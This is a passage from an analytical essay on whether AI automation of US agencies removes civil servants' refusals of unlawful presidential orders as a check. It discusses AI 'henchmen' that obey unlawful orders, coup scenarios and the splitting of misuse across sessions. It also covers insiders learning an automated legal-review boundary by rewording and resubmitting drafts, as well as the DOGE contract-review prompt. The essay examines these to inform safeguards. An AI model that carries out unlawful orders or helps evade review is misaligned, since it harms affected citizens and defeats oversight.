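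If the president instead orders the stricter but lawful reviews, the defence of refusal fails. An examiner who objects can tell her manager or resign. If she lets the files pile up, she replaces the voters' judgment with her own in a way that nobody can correct. *Slaughter’s Silence* (Bednar, 2026) cites studies in which federal employees took roughly the same view, that they should advise appointees candidly and leave the decision to them.

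The hard case is an order whose legality is uncertain. Suppose the president tells the agency to read one word of the statute more narrowly than it ever has, and no court has ruled on the new reading. The examiners think it is illegal, and the agency's chief lawyer disagrees. Officials who may refuse any order they believe is illegal can turn almost any policy dispute into a legal one. But if they must obey until a court rules, thousands of people may lose their income for a year because of a mistake.

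Officials who doubted that an order was legal have sometimes been right and sometimes wrong. The Government Accountability Office agreed with those who doubted that withholding Ukraine's aid was legal. Sherk describes a case in which appointees told a career lawyer to write a memo justifying states' return to their pre-pandemic voting rules. The lawyer wrote that the law forbade it, but according to Sherk the Supreme Court later took the opposite view.

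Conservative officials have made similar claims against a Democratic president. In 2012 a group of immigration officers argued that President Obama's programme for people brought to the country as children would force them to break a statute. They sued instead of refusing to carry it out. A district judge thought they were probably right about the statute but dismissed the case because federal employees had to take such complaints through the civil service system. An appeals court later held that they had no standing to sue.

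When the law is uncertain, how an official resists matters more than how confident the official feels. An official who sues or tells an inspector general leaves the decision to someone with authority to make it, while one who secretly delays makes the decision alone. Open refusal falls in between, since a superior can see it and respond. The case for refusing outright is stronger when nobody can undo the harm. No later ruling could undo the waterboarding that government lawyers approved in 2002, whereas an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped, although the claimant may have lost her home in the meantime.

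### Who decides what is lawful?

Inside the executive branch, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually settles disputed questions of law. The White House or an agency asks it a question, its lawyers write an opinion, and that opinion stands unless the attorney general or the president overrules it. The office does not publish all its opinions. The advantage of having one office interpret a statute, instead of each examiner, is that claimants in Ohio and Oregon get the same law. But when officials doubt a president's order, the office that answers them is led by the president's appointee.

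In February 2025 Trump tightened this control with an executive order that forbids employees to present a reading of the law as the position of the United States if it contradicts the president's or the attorney general's, unless they have permission. Once the attorney general has rejected a career lawyer's view, the lawyer can no longer put it in an agency's brief or regulation. An official may still believe an order is illegal, and a court may still agree.

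Courts can overrule the executive branch, but they usually act after an order has taken effect, and they sometimes change the law. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving any of the reasons the statute required. A unanimous Supreme Court had upheld that requirement in 1935. When lower courts ordered her reinstatement, an appeals court said the government had "no likelihood of success" on appeal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The statute and the 1935 ruling would have supported an official who refused to process her dismissal that spring, but in June 2026 the Supreme Court held that Trump had been entitled to fire her.

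Officials who refuse an order can therefore lose even when every available legal authority supports them. That risk does not excuse obeying an order as plainly illegal as the one about voting districts, but it does make it unwise to rely solely on individual employees' legal judgment to stop unlawful orders.

### How US law has moved

The outcome of a removal case depends on the official's rank. Principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries and commissioners, answer directly to the president. Inferior officers also exercise significant authority, but a principal officer supervises them. Other employees, including most career officials, rank below both.

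| Case | Who lost the job, or faced losing it | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Perkins* (1886) | A naval cadet engineer | Congress may limit the removal of inferior officers whom department heads appoint |
| *Myers v. United States* (1926) | A postmaster | The president may fire him without the Senate's consent |
| *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) | A trade commissioner | Congress may protect members of such commissions |
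| *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) | The single head of a consumer agency | Congress may not protect her |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026) | A trade commissioner | Congress may not protect her; the 1935 precedent falls |
| *Trump v. Cook* (June 2026) | A governor of the central bank | Congress may protect her, because of the bank's distinct history |
| *Comey v. Department of Justice* (October 2026, trial court) | A career prosecutor | The president's constitutional power does not override civil service law |

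*Slaughter* concerned a principal officer, and Bednar thinks the only defensible reading limits the ruling to that rank. But Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates", a word that could cover a Social Security clerk, and did not repeat the assurance he gave in a 2010 case that the civil service was safe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that if the president must control everyone who wields executive power, including "the lowest officers", the majority's logic extends beyond commissioners. At the hearing, the government did not deny that its reasoning applied to inferior officers and might apply to career staff. Gillian Metzger, an administrative law specialist at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that the language was "exceptionally broad", though she noted that other precedents still protect federal workers.

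Judge Furman relied on those precedents in ruling for Maurene Comey. He wrote that the Supreme Court had let Congress restrict the removal of inferior officers for nearly two centuries, and that a lower court could not assume the justices had abandoned the rule without saying so. He awarded her back pay up to December 2025, when, he inferred, she had taken another job. Chuzi (2026), who represents fired employees, argues in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this decision and another, in favour of a dismissed official named Comans, should help career staff who received similar termination letters. The next important test is the immigration judges' case, which the full Federal Circuit was expected to take up in the autumn, according to CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test* (2026).

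A president can reclassify career officials to make them easier to dismiss, and this needs no constitutional ruling. Trump first ordered the change in October 2020 under the name Schedule F, President Biden revoked it three months later, and Trump revived it on his first day back in office. The new version, Schedule Policy/Career, says officials need not personally support the president but must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability", as quoted by American University. The government can dismiss them if they do not. The same sentence makes this duty subject to their constitutional oath, so officials may formally still refuse an unconstitutional order, but they will have trouble enforcing that exception without the right to appeal a dismissal to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

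After the June 2026 order, agencies had one week to move the roughly 8,000 posts to at-will employment (Wagner, 2026, *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*). The White House said the change would improve accountability (Hunt, 2026, *Thousands of US federal employees moved to new employment terms*). Outsiders have struggled to check which jobs it covers, and *More than 50 Dem lawmakers demand more Schedule F transparency* (Wagner, 2026) found that the administration had published very little about them. The category may grow, since by August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (Heckman, 2026, *State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*). Lawsuits against the policy were under way in June, according to Bednar.

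Many officials already expect punishment if they speak up. In 2024, 72 percent of federal employees said they could report a violation of the law without fear of reprisal. In a later survey that Bednar cites, only 22.5 percent were confident they could do so without retaliation. The two surveys worded the question differently, so the true fall may be smaller or larger. Bednar attributes the drop in morale to the administration's wider treatment of the workforce, and his explanation does not involve AI.

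### Would an AI that follows the president be more accountable?

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) rejects the argument that, if resistance by officials is undemocratic, replacing them with software that does what the president wants could be an improvement. He imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which agencies would have to consult before they acted. The Supreme Court has stressed that the president and vice president are the only officials elected by the whole nation. On the reasoning Rozenshtein rejects, millions of decisions that match the president's preferences would therefore be the height of democratic accountability.

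He sees this as the absurd end point of the unitary executive theory. The theory's supporters want to remove friction such as expert dissent and professional independence, but that friction may help prevent tyranny. He once worked as a lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division, and jokes that this made him part of the "deep state".

Jack Goldsmith, the lawyer who withdrew the main torture opinion in 2004, pressed Rozenshtein on this question in a recorded conversation, *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldsmith observed that presidents since Jefferson have tried to control the bureaucracy, and that the president, unlike the bureaucracy, is elected. When Rozenshtein brought up dictatorship, Goldsmith asked why the word applied if voters chose the president and the AI obeyed the law.

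Rozenshtein answered that the argument relies heavily on the assumption about obeying the law, and that nobody is sure how to build such a system or whether Congress could require one. He also suggested that people imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose. He thinks the balance between president, Congress and career officials may express what voters want better than the president alone does. But he conceded that the disagreement depends on one's view of the unitary executive and of democracy.

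Sherk's evidence is the best support for Goldsmith's side. An AI would not stall a draft rule for a year because it disliked the policy, or leave appointees to learn from court filings what their own agency was arguing. Voters could judge a president on policies that had taken effect, and the president could no longer blame the bureaucracy for failures.

The best reply uses Roberts's own concern with blame. Rozenshtein estimates that even a diligent president can attend to perhaps thirty major issues. On everything else, the AI would have to guess what the president would want, so neither the voters nor the president would have made the decision. A president who disliked the result could blame the AI for misreading him. Even a prominent decision can be hard to predict. Goldsmith raised the example of a second military strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025, which Trump later said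 he would not have wanted. Rozenshtein, judging by what he knew of Trump, thought that he would "absolutely" have ordered it, though he also called Trump's preferences unstable. A model trained on a president's record may likewise predict a decision that the president says he would not have made.

Accountability also requires voters to find out what the government has done. They learned of the hold on Ukraine's aid and the alleged bargain over Mayor Adams partly because officials put their objections in writing. An AI that only applied the president's preferences would have had no reason to write them.

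## How would automation remove the check?

An official's refusal gives a president trouble because the president needs that official, or somebody similar, to get the work done. AI could reduce that need. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that advances in AI will strengthen the president at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it. Step by step, the part of their argument that concerns officials runs as follows:

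1. Officials who refuse unlawful orders sometimes stop them, and more often delay or expose them.
2. AI systems will take over so much of officials' work that an unlawful order will need far fewer people.
3. The AI systems will carry out unlawful orders that some officials would have refused.
4. The people who remain will not refuse often enough to make up for the loss.
5. Courts, Congress and the press will find out too late, or not at all.
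6. Therefore, unless something replaces it, a check on the executive will disappear.

The cases from Nixon to 2026 support the first premise in that modest form. Automation therefore mainly threatens the time and information that refusals have given judges, legislators and reporters. The other premises are predictions, and any of them could be wrong.

### How much of the work will AI take over?

Agencies buy and install software through a process that O'Keefe and colleagues call "famously slow and clumsy". They expect government to keep lagging behind private firms and concede that AI has not yet transformed the executive branch. This is a good reason to doubt that the check will vanish within a year or two. It is less reassuring over a decade, because purchases accumulate and a later president inherits all of them.

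Peterson (2026) models that inheritance mathematically in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. Lawmakers and agencies first set up safeguards, such as independent review. A government under pressure to cut costs then automates its agencies. A new leader, who may want to escape legal limits, takes office and uses whatever systems are in place. Automation saves money quickly, while safeguards need statutes, staff and budgets, so in the model a burst of cost-cutting can make the inherited system dangerous without anyone intending it. Later governments may repair it only in part, because rebuilding a working system is expensive. The model shows how the danger could arise, but it contains no data and so can't show how likely the danger is. Peterson expects the danger to be smaller where AI only advises officials.

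Once the systems are running, a new leader can redirect them easily. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe the number and continuity of civil servants as "ballast" that slows institutional change. Rewriting the instructions of an AI that does their work is far easier than dismissing and replacing tens of thousands of people. They suggest that a single change to a prompt could make a welfare programme favour one group over another. They concede that being able to redirect the systems so easily could also let a new government carry out its voters' wishes sooner, which is what Sherk wants.

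AI might not have to do the job well to remove the check. Salvaggio (2025), in *Anatomy of an AI Coup*, argues that it only has to look like a plausible substitute for long enough to displace the staff. He is right that a dismissed examiner can no longer refuse an order. But a poor system also limits which orders a leader can have carried out. Nixon's audits needed people who could understand a tax return, so a crude AI would have been little use to him. Such a system could do more harm when the order is to stop something, such as payments, grants or inspections.

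Leaders may also want automation for the control it gives them. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, whose loyalty they had to earn and keep. Advanced AI could give one person a workforce loyal to nobody else. The report is mainly about the seizure of power, not the daily work of agencies, and it assumes AI well beyond what existed in 2025, including robots that can replace soldiers. But it lists replacing civil servants among the ways a head of state could remove checks, and the researchers find this especially worrying in bodies meant to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

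However, a leader may distrust AI too much to depend on it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson agreed that a president would be unwise to give control of an army to an AI system they knew did not reliably follow its principal's wishes. But a president could trust a system that only seemed reliable.

*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) gives leaders another reason for caution. Automated systems can filter the reports that reach the top and supply the starting text for every draft, leaving the leader in charge in name but out of touch with the state. Its example is Robodebt, an automated Australian scheme that demanded repayments from welfare recipients and treated each debt as correct unless the recipient could show otherwise. *The Chancellor Trap* argues that this shielded the cabinet from complaints that would have overwhelmed an office doing the same work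 by hand. The comparison is speculative, since governments persisted with harmful policies long before they had computers. But a leader who accepts it has a selfish reason to keep some people who will object.

### Fifty officials, five officials or one model

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unlawful order needs 50 officials to act in turn, and that each independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all 50 comply is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 percent, so the chance that at least one refuses is about 92 percent. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 5 officials, the chance of at least one refusal falls to about 23 percent.

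Suppose also that the president replaces everyone who refuses, that each replacement takes 14 days, and that newcomers are as likely to refuse as the people they replaced. The average number of refusals per post is then 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. With fifty posts, the president can expect about 2.6 refusals and 37 days of delay, compared with about a quarter of one refusal and 4 days of delay with five posts.

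The order eventually goes through in both cases, but a 37-day delay gives a court time to hear both sides and a reporter time to confirm a story. The size of the difference depends on how the work is arranged. If all the officials act at the same time, so the president can fill several vacancies at once, the expected delay falls from about 15 days to about 3.

Five officials would offer the same 92 percent chance of a refusal as fifty only if each had about a 40 percent chance of refusing. They are more likely to become less willing to refuse, because a president with five posts to fill can choose the people carefully. Nixon's aides needed only one willing assistant commissioner to get tax information.

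The assumption that officials decide independently is also unrealistic. Officials watch one another, and seeing colleagues object or stay silent can lead them to do the same. In January 2021, for example, the Justice Department's leaders threatened to resign as a group. The assumption is even less realistic for AI, because an agency may run thousands of copies of one model, and copies given the same instructions tend to act alike. In the extreme case, all of them comply or all of them refuse.

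| Who carries out the order | Chance that anyone refuses | Effect of the refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 50 independent officials | 92% | An expected delay of 37 days |
| 5 independent officials | 23% | An expected delay of 4 days |
| 50 copies of one model that refuses such orders 5% of the time | 5% | All 50 tasks stop until someone changes the model, its instructions or the order |

Automation would make the check all-or-nothing. A model that almost always refused unlawful orders would be a stronger check than the 50 officials, because the president could not get around it by replacing one clerk. A model that almost always complied would be no check. The outcome would depend on a few decisions about how to train and instruct the model, and on who made them.

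Real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. A model's answers depend partly on the wording of the request and partly on chance, so copies working on different files will sometimes act differently. An agency could buy models from several companies to make their errors less alike. But Peterson notes that separate systems often share tools, training data and testing routines, and that the same trick sometimes defeats models from different companies.

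If a model refuses an order, a president can also have staff submit it again. An official who has refused an order will remember it and may warn colleagues, but a model usually treats a repeated request as new unless the agency keeps a record of earlier refusals and gives the model access to it.

Peterson analyses a similar tactic against automated legal review. If an agency uses AI to pass or flag proposed actions, insiders who want to do something of doubtful legality can submit a draft, see why the system flagged it, reword it and resubmit it. Peterson calls the boundary between what passes and what gets flagged the "alignment surface", and argues that a stable boundary is easier to learn.

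If each draft has a probability *q* of passing and then surviving long enough to do damage, the chance that at least one of *M* drafts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*M*. If *q* is 2 percent, another invented figure, that chance is 87 percent for a hundred drafts and 18 percent for ten. The same formula gave 92 percent for the fifty officials, but here the repeated chances help the leader. Peterson therefore recommends limiting how many versions insiders can test, keeping the people who review an action separate from those who carry it out, and making it quicker to challenge and reverse what gets through.

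### Would AI carry out orders that officials refuse?

Officials' reasons to refuse unlawful orders include legal protection, the risk of later prosecution, and their own moral and political commitments. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that none of these applies to an AI system by default, so developers will build government systems to obey the president unless the law requires otherwise.

In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) call such a system an "AI henchman", meaning an AI agent that is loyal to its principal (the person it works for) and willing to break the law for that person. A henchman breaks the law only when doing so serves its principal better than obeying it. They propose instead law-following AI, which would refuse unlawful orders.

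Their most dramatic example comes from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, the 2024 case on whether former presidents can face prosecution for official acts. She imagined a president ordering Seal Team Six, a Navy commando unit, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune, the commandos would have a legal duty to refuse, and they could go to prison if they obeyed. Goldsmith has called the threat of punishing subordinates "a very powerful check" on executive officials, but no court can imprison an AI agent. Schmitz and Bryson say that ordinary offices also rely on officials being moral agents, people who answer for what they do.

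The example is a long way from what an agency could automate today, because an AI agent that works at a computer cannot storm a house. Rozenshtein's model of the president's preferences is closer to what an agency could automate. He argues that the limits on presidential control have always been more practical than legal. He recalls Harry Truman's prediction that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to being obeyed, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". Officials delay, misread their instructions, or do not know what the president wants.

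The model would address all of these problems at once. Agencies could use it to check every memo, meeting agenda and staff recommendation against the president's priorities. Staff would occasionally show the president a sample of its judgments and correct the model.

Such a model could weaken refusal even if its use were legal and it replaced no one. A memo warning that the president's plan breaks a statute would probably get a poor score. The memo's author has a superior who would see that score before reading the memo, and staff would soon learn to write memos that score well. The effect would depend on how the agency used the scores. A cabinet secretary who wanted to hear bad news could use the same model to find the dissenting memos and read those first.

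Some of the discretion that AI removes is not a check on unlawful orders. Rozenshtein points out that the government has never had enough staff to enforce every law, so prosecutors and agencies choose their cases, and some offenders get mercy. He imagines an immigration system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts proceedings against them. An order to build it might be lawful. Officials could no longer quietly set aside sympathetic cases, and whether that is a loss depends on the argument about democracy, not the one about lawbreaking.

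Forethought disagrees with O'Keefe and colleagues about what will happen by default. It expects pressure to make government AI follow laws, rules and ethical norms, and close scrutiny of military and government systems. It says these systems will not be "slavishly loyal" to leaders unless something goes wrong.

It then describes how things might go wrong. In one scenario, a popular president orders the use of AI throughout the executive branch and insists that it put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the plan goes ahead. In another, a military system is told to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has specified which takes priority when they conflict. A war or pandemic could also lead a government to rush through a purchase without the usual review.

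O'Keefe and colleagues ask what kind of AI a president would get if the law imposed no specific requirements, while Forethought also considers what companies, soldiers, legislators and the public would demand. Companies matter because agencies mostly buy models instead of training their own, and the large commercial developers already train their models to decline some requests. An agency that wanted an AI henchman would have to obtain a modified model, find one with weaker limits, or phrase its orders so that the existing limits do not apply.

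A lack of fear does not necessarily make AI more obedient. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that a well-aligned system pursues its objectives because of how it was trained, not because of rewards and punishments, and calls this an improvement on human officials. Fear of prosecution leads some officials to refuse unlawful orders, but others obey because they are afraid of losing their salaries. An AI has no salary or pension for a president to threaten. If its developers trained it to put the statute first, it might refuse where a frightened examiner would comply. O'Keefe and colleagues must therefore claim both that AI lacks human incentives and that the executive will decide what its AI is trained and instructed to do.

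### Who could still refuse?

Even a heavily automated agency needs engineers, administrators and a supplier. An engineer who declines to add voting districts to the prompt can block more than any single examiner, because every file passes through the system. Forethought adds that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service on its own, so a company can set limits that a president cannot remove by order alone.

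These people may not make up for the officials who have gone. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that data centres and trained models are easier to control than skills spread across a large human workforce. Schneier and Sanders warn that a few companies dominate the market, and that political leaders can pressure companies that also want their favour. An agency can also avoid the supplier by using an open-weight model, which its developer has published for others to download and run. Rozenshtein gives the example of Meta, which cannot stop the government from using its Llama models in ways the company dislikes.

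Automation can also weaken officials who keep their jobs. A threat to resign carries weight because the employer needs the work. If one willing lawyer with a capable AI could have produced most of the drafts for the Yale lawsuit, the Justice Department section's refusal to work on it would have mattered much less. Sherk would count that as a gain, since he regarded the lawsuit as legitimate policy. But the section would also lose that leverage against an unlawful order.

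Senior appointees get their leverage from the scandal their resignations would cause. When Rosen, Donoghue and Cipollone resisted in January 2021, Trump had other people who could type letters, but he faced a public scandal. AI would not make mass resignations at the top less embarrassing. Automation should therefore weaken career officials more than the appointees who produced the clearest successes. It could still weaken the appointees indirectly, because they often rely on career staff to tell them that something is wrong.

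Staff who stay at their desks but decline to take part may achieve little. Davidson told AXRP that today's leaders need broad support, so they have to offer justifications that people with some scruples can accept. With AI, they would need fewer such people. He also suggested that a coup might succeed with a loyal tenth of the AI systems if the other nine-tenths did nothing in the crisis. The figure is a guess about a coup, but a similar problem could arise in an agency. If one system can stop the disability payments, the remaining examiners cannot prevent it just by declining to help.

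Monitoring would make it harder for officials to refuse together. Rozenshtein notes that federal email is centrally managed and that employees can expect little privacy on government systems. Software that can sort replies to one email can also search every message for tone, loyalty or dissent. Officials thinking of refusing usually want to know whether their colleagues agree. If asking in writing is dangerous, each may assume nobody else objects. They can still talk in a corridor or on their own phones, but that helps less when colleagues are in another city.

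Automation can also divide an order so that nobody sees the whole. In the disability example, the manager who sorted the files by voting district knew what the order meant. If an AI selects the files, each examiner receives ordinary cases, and nobody notices that they come from the same districts. Agencies divided work before AI, but a person had to coordinate the parts and could refuse to do so.

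Splitting the task would also make an AI less likely to refuse. Forethought warns that some misuse is visible only across many sessions, each of which looks legitimate. A model asked to list claimants by postcode, then to rank the list, then to draft letters, may have no reason to decline any of the three requests. Forethought recommends that people review the logs for patterns afterwards and compare each user's requests with that user's official duties. This could work if the reviewers do not report to the person who gave the order.

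### Would anyone find out in time?

Many scandals became public because someone inside talked. O'Keefe and colleagues expect government AI to keep secrets, because agencies will insist on it, and they fear that officials will then give their most controversial tasks to AI. White House counsel John Dean had to hand IRS commissioner Johnnie Walters two lists of names, which Walters kept in a safe. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, by contrast, imagine AI at the tax agency selecting political opponents for audit without leaving any record of the decision. The victims would struggle to show a court that the government had punished them for their views.

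But an AI system can also be easier to examine than a person. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that checking an AI's work generally takes fewer resources than producing it, and that an audit, once designed, can cover many systems and cases. An inspector could test an audit-selection system in a way that nobody could test a human tax official. The inspector would give the system ten thousand invented tax returns in matched pairs, identical except that one taxpayer in each pair had donated to the president's opponents. If the system chose the donors more often, the inspector would have strong evidence of bias, even without a record of intent.

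The inspector would need access to the system as the agency actually uses it, including its system prompt and data sources. A president who controls the inspector, or keeps the system classified, can deny that access. Detailed records may also help insiders evade review. In Peterson's model, early standardisation reduces abuse because outsiders can spot obvious violations. Past a certain point, further standardisation may help insiders get through review more than it helps outsiders catch them. Peterson concedes that clear rules might instead shrink the grey area that insiders exploit. The practical advice is to give overseers detailed records while limiting the feedback insiders get from the review system.

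Automation could also let an agency act before a court can stop it. A court can stop an unlawful action only after someone has noticed it, found a lawyer and asked for an order. When human staff cut off benefits, the first letters go out weeks before the last, and the first claimants can sue on behalf of the rest. An automated agency could stop a hundred thousand payments overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that remedies after the event are harder to obtain, especially against the federal government, and may not repair the damage. Some damage is easier to repair than other damage. A court could order the agency to restart the payments, and the same system could do so just as quickly, but a court can't undo the disclosure of a leaked tax file.

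In Rozenshtein's example, a counterattack happens too fast for even the president to take part in the decision. At 3:47 one morning, a foreign military's AI probes the American power grid. An American system detects the probe, selects a counterattack under authority that officials delegated in advance, and disrupts the foreign military's networks within about three minutes. An officer learns of the operation at 3:51, the president hears about it over breakfast, and congressional leaders find out later from the news. Nobody gives an order that morning or has a chance to refuse one. The only people who could have refused are those who set the rules in advance, perhaps years earlier and without knowing how the system would apply them.

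Victims may also be unable to tell who acted. People can usually establish whether the person at the door is a federal officer, although O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that immigration agents have recently worn masks. An AI agent acting online need not reveal that it belongs to a government. If it broke into a rival politician's accounts, the politician might not know whom to sue, and a court would have nobody to question. Human hackers who work for governments have already hidden their identities for decades, but they know who gave the order and can be made to testify, whereas an AI agent's records may belong to the agency that sent it.

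## What did US agencies automate in 2025 and 2026?

The first real test of whether AI is replacing officials who might refuse unlawful orders began in January 2025, when President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on his first day back in office. DOGE was a team to modernise federal technology and cut spending and staff, and the businessman Elon Musk led it for the first four months. The AI tools that agencies are known to have used mostly helped staff with routine work or recommended cuts for people to review. Many people assumed that AI was replacing employees, because DOGE promoted it while the government was losing hundreds of thousands of them, but much of the press coverage described plans or sales pitches.

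### A chatbot and a layoff calculator

In March 2025 DOGE gave about 1,500 government workers a chatbot called GSAi, after a pilot with about 150 people at the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* that the project was already months old and DOGE sped up its release. The chatbot ran on models from Meta and from Anthropic, which later had a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on the use of its models. One employee called the chatbot "about as good as an intern". An internal memo suggested using it to draft emails, summarise text and write code, and told staff not to enter internal documents.

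GSAi was not allowed to see the agency's internal papers, so it could not decide a claim or choose a contractor, and the same people continued to make every decision. The GSA had dismissed more than 1,000 employees the month before the wider release, without first finding out whether the chatbot could do their work. Nolan suggests that the chatbot might help to justify the firings by making the remaining staff more productive.

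AutoRIF caused more alarm. Agencies had used the program for decades for "reductions in force", the formal procedure for federal layoffs. In February 2025 WIRED magazine reported that DOGE engineers were modifying it. In *Seems a bit DOGE-y*, Kunkler (2025) described a new worry among federal workers that an algorithm would fire them, and noted that it was unclear what the changes were.

The revised program, renamed the Workforce Reshaping Tool, contains no AI, according to OPM's *Privacy Impact Assessment for Workforce Reshaping Tool (WRT)* (2025). A personnel officer uploads each employee's type of appointment, tenure, veteran status, length of service and performance ratings. The program then applies fixed rules from the layoff regulation and ranks employees by the strength of their claim to stay. An officer who applied the same rules correctly by hand would get the same ranking.

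Even so, ordinary software like this could weaken refusal by reducing the number of people in a position to refuse. Nick Bednar, the law professor who studied the *Slaughter* ruling, told Reuters that the software would let agencies remove "a massive number of federal employees" if it worked, The Independent reported. An agency that can do the calculations faster needs fewer personnel officers to carry out a layoff, lawful or not.

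### Reading employees' email

In late January 2025 OPM sent federal employees an email titled "A Fork in the Road", which offered them several months' pay if they resigned. About 75,000 accepted, according to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*. WIRED later reported that DOGE staff at OPM had used Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, to sort the replies. The sorting was clerical work, since employees accepted by replying with the word "resign".

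In February 2025, OPM emailed employees asking them to list about five things they had done that week, and Musk announced that failing to answer would count as resigning. Three unnamed sources told NBC News that a language model would read the answers and determine whether each person's work was "mission-critical". If that had happened, AI would have supplied the judgements behind dismissals.

It probably did not happen on any scale. OPM told agencies that answering was voluntary and that silence did not count as resignation. Musk wrote that employees only had to type some words and press send to pass the test. Many employees never answered, because the FBI, the State Department and several other agencies told their staff not to. Managers at the Environmental Protection Agency sent out sample answers, so a model would partly have been assessing what the managers wrote. Some of the agencies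 that told staff not to answer were led by close allies of the president, such as the FBI director, Kash Patel. As in the Nixon and Trump cases, people near the top could resist more easily than the employees who received the email.

There is less evidence that AI monitored employees directly. In April 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions with DOGE. According to Tech Policy Press, the Army confirmed that it used a tool called CamoGPT but did not explain how it worked. The tool reportedly searched Army records for references to diversity programmes. Similar software could also search staff messages for dissent, though that is a different use from searching records for banned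 terms.

Employees may censor themselves whether or not anyone is watching. An anonymous OPM employee says in *The federal government shed 385,000 employees last year* (Rogelberg, 2026) that a handful of colleagues answered official staff surveys more positively than they felt, partly because they feared surveillance. This is one person's account of a few others, but it matches Rozenshtein's concern that officials under surveillance cannot safely find out who agrees with them. The legal group Democracy Forward has sued two departments for records that might show whether employees are being watched. Its *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used* lists employee surveillance among the subjects of the group's unanswered requests.

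### The Veterans Affairs contract tool

The best-documented tool was built to review contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and pays benefits for veterans. In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. DOGE sent the VA Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who had founded a small e-commerce company and had no experience in health care or government. He started on March 17 and finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He told ProPublica, a news organisation that obtained the code, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in the time allowed. The VA puts the number at 76,000.

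The program sent the text of each contract to an OpenAI model twice. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value, then decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Both times the program sent only the first 10,000 characters, or about 2,500 words, which left out most of a long contract. OpenAI had models that could take more than fifty times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older one that the VA was already paying for.

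Under the prompt, the model was supposed to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and flag diversity programmes and work that VA employees could easily do themselves. The prompt did not define a diversity programme, explain how the VA operates or identify the contracts that federal law requires. The model also had to judge whether prices were reasonable without any prices to compare. ProPublica found that nearly every justification contained some version of the phrase "direct patient care". In a third of cases the model flagged a contract because staff could supposedly do the work, although Lavingia acknowledged that the VA was under a hiring freeze.

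The model made some absurd mistakes. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, including some worth as little as $35,000. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from patients. It also recommended canceling a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely, even though it had recorded every detail of the contract as "not found."

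The instructions also pushed the model towards cancellation. ProPublica found that the only clarifications added in response to past errors were about contracts that earlier versions had failed to flag. Lavingia guessed that someone at DOGE had told him the script was not "aggressive enough". A contracting officer told the same thing might have asked what was wrong with the first review, but Lavingia could change the prompt and run the script again.

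The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia put them at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees, and he said no contract was cancelled "without human review". The department's spokesman said contracting experts and senior staff examined each proposal more than once. By June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the flagged contracts, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The VA had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, but would not identify them.

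These figures partly support Lavingia. Even if all 600 cancelled contracts had been on his list, the VA had left about 70 percent of the flagged contracts in place by then. He also said staff corrected the false values. Human review evidently stopped, or at least delayed, most of the recommended cancellations.

How carefully people reviewed the rest is unknown. Many VA employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract, and one email limited their justification to 255 characters. Reviews were therefore already rushed before the AI was used. The AI added a long list of targets, each with a plausible reason, that no employee had to think of or put their name to.

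The cancellations may have been lawful, since the government can usually end a contract for its own convenience. But the same arrangement could be used to carry out an unlawful order. An instruction to flag companies whose owners had donated to the president's opponents would have added one line. Lavingia could have refused to write it, and a reviewer might have noticed the pattern, but no contracting officer would have had to identify the donors.

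The case also supports the argument that AI is easier to audit than officials are. Lavingia posted his code online, with Musk's permission by his own account, and outside experts could point to the exact instructions that caused the errors. If DOGE had instead told contracting officers in a meeting to be tougher, there would have been much less to examine. But the code's release depended on one engineer's choice, and DOGE dismissed him after he gave a magazine interview about his work.

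### Software for repealing rules

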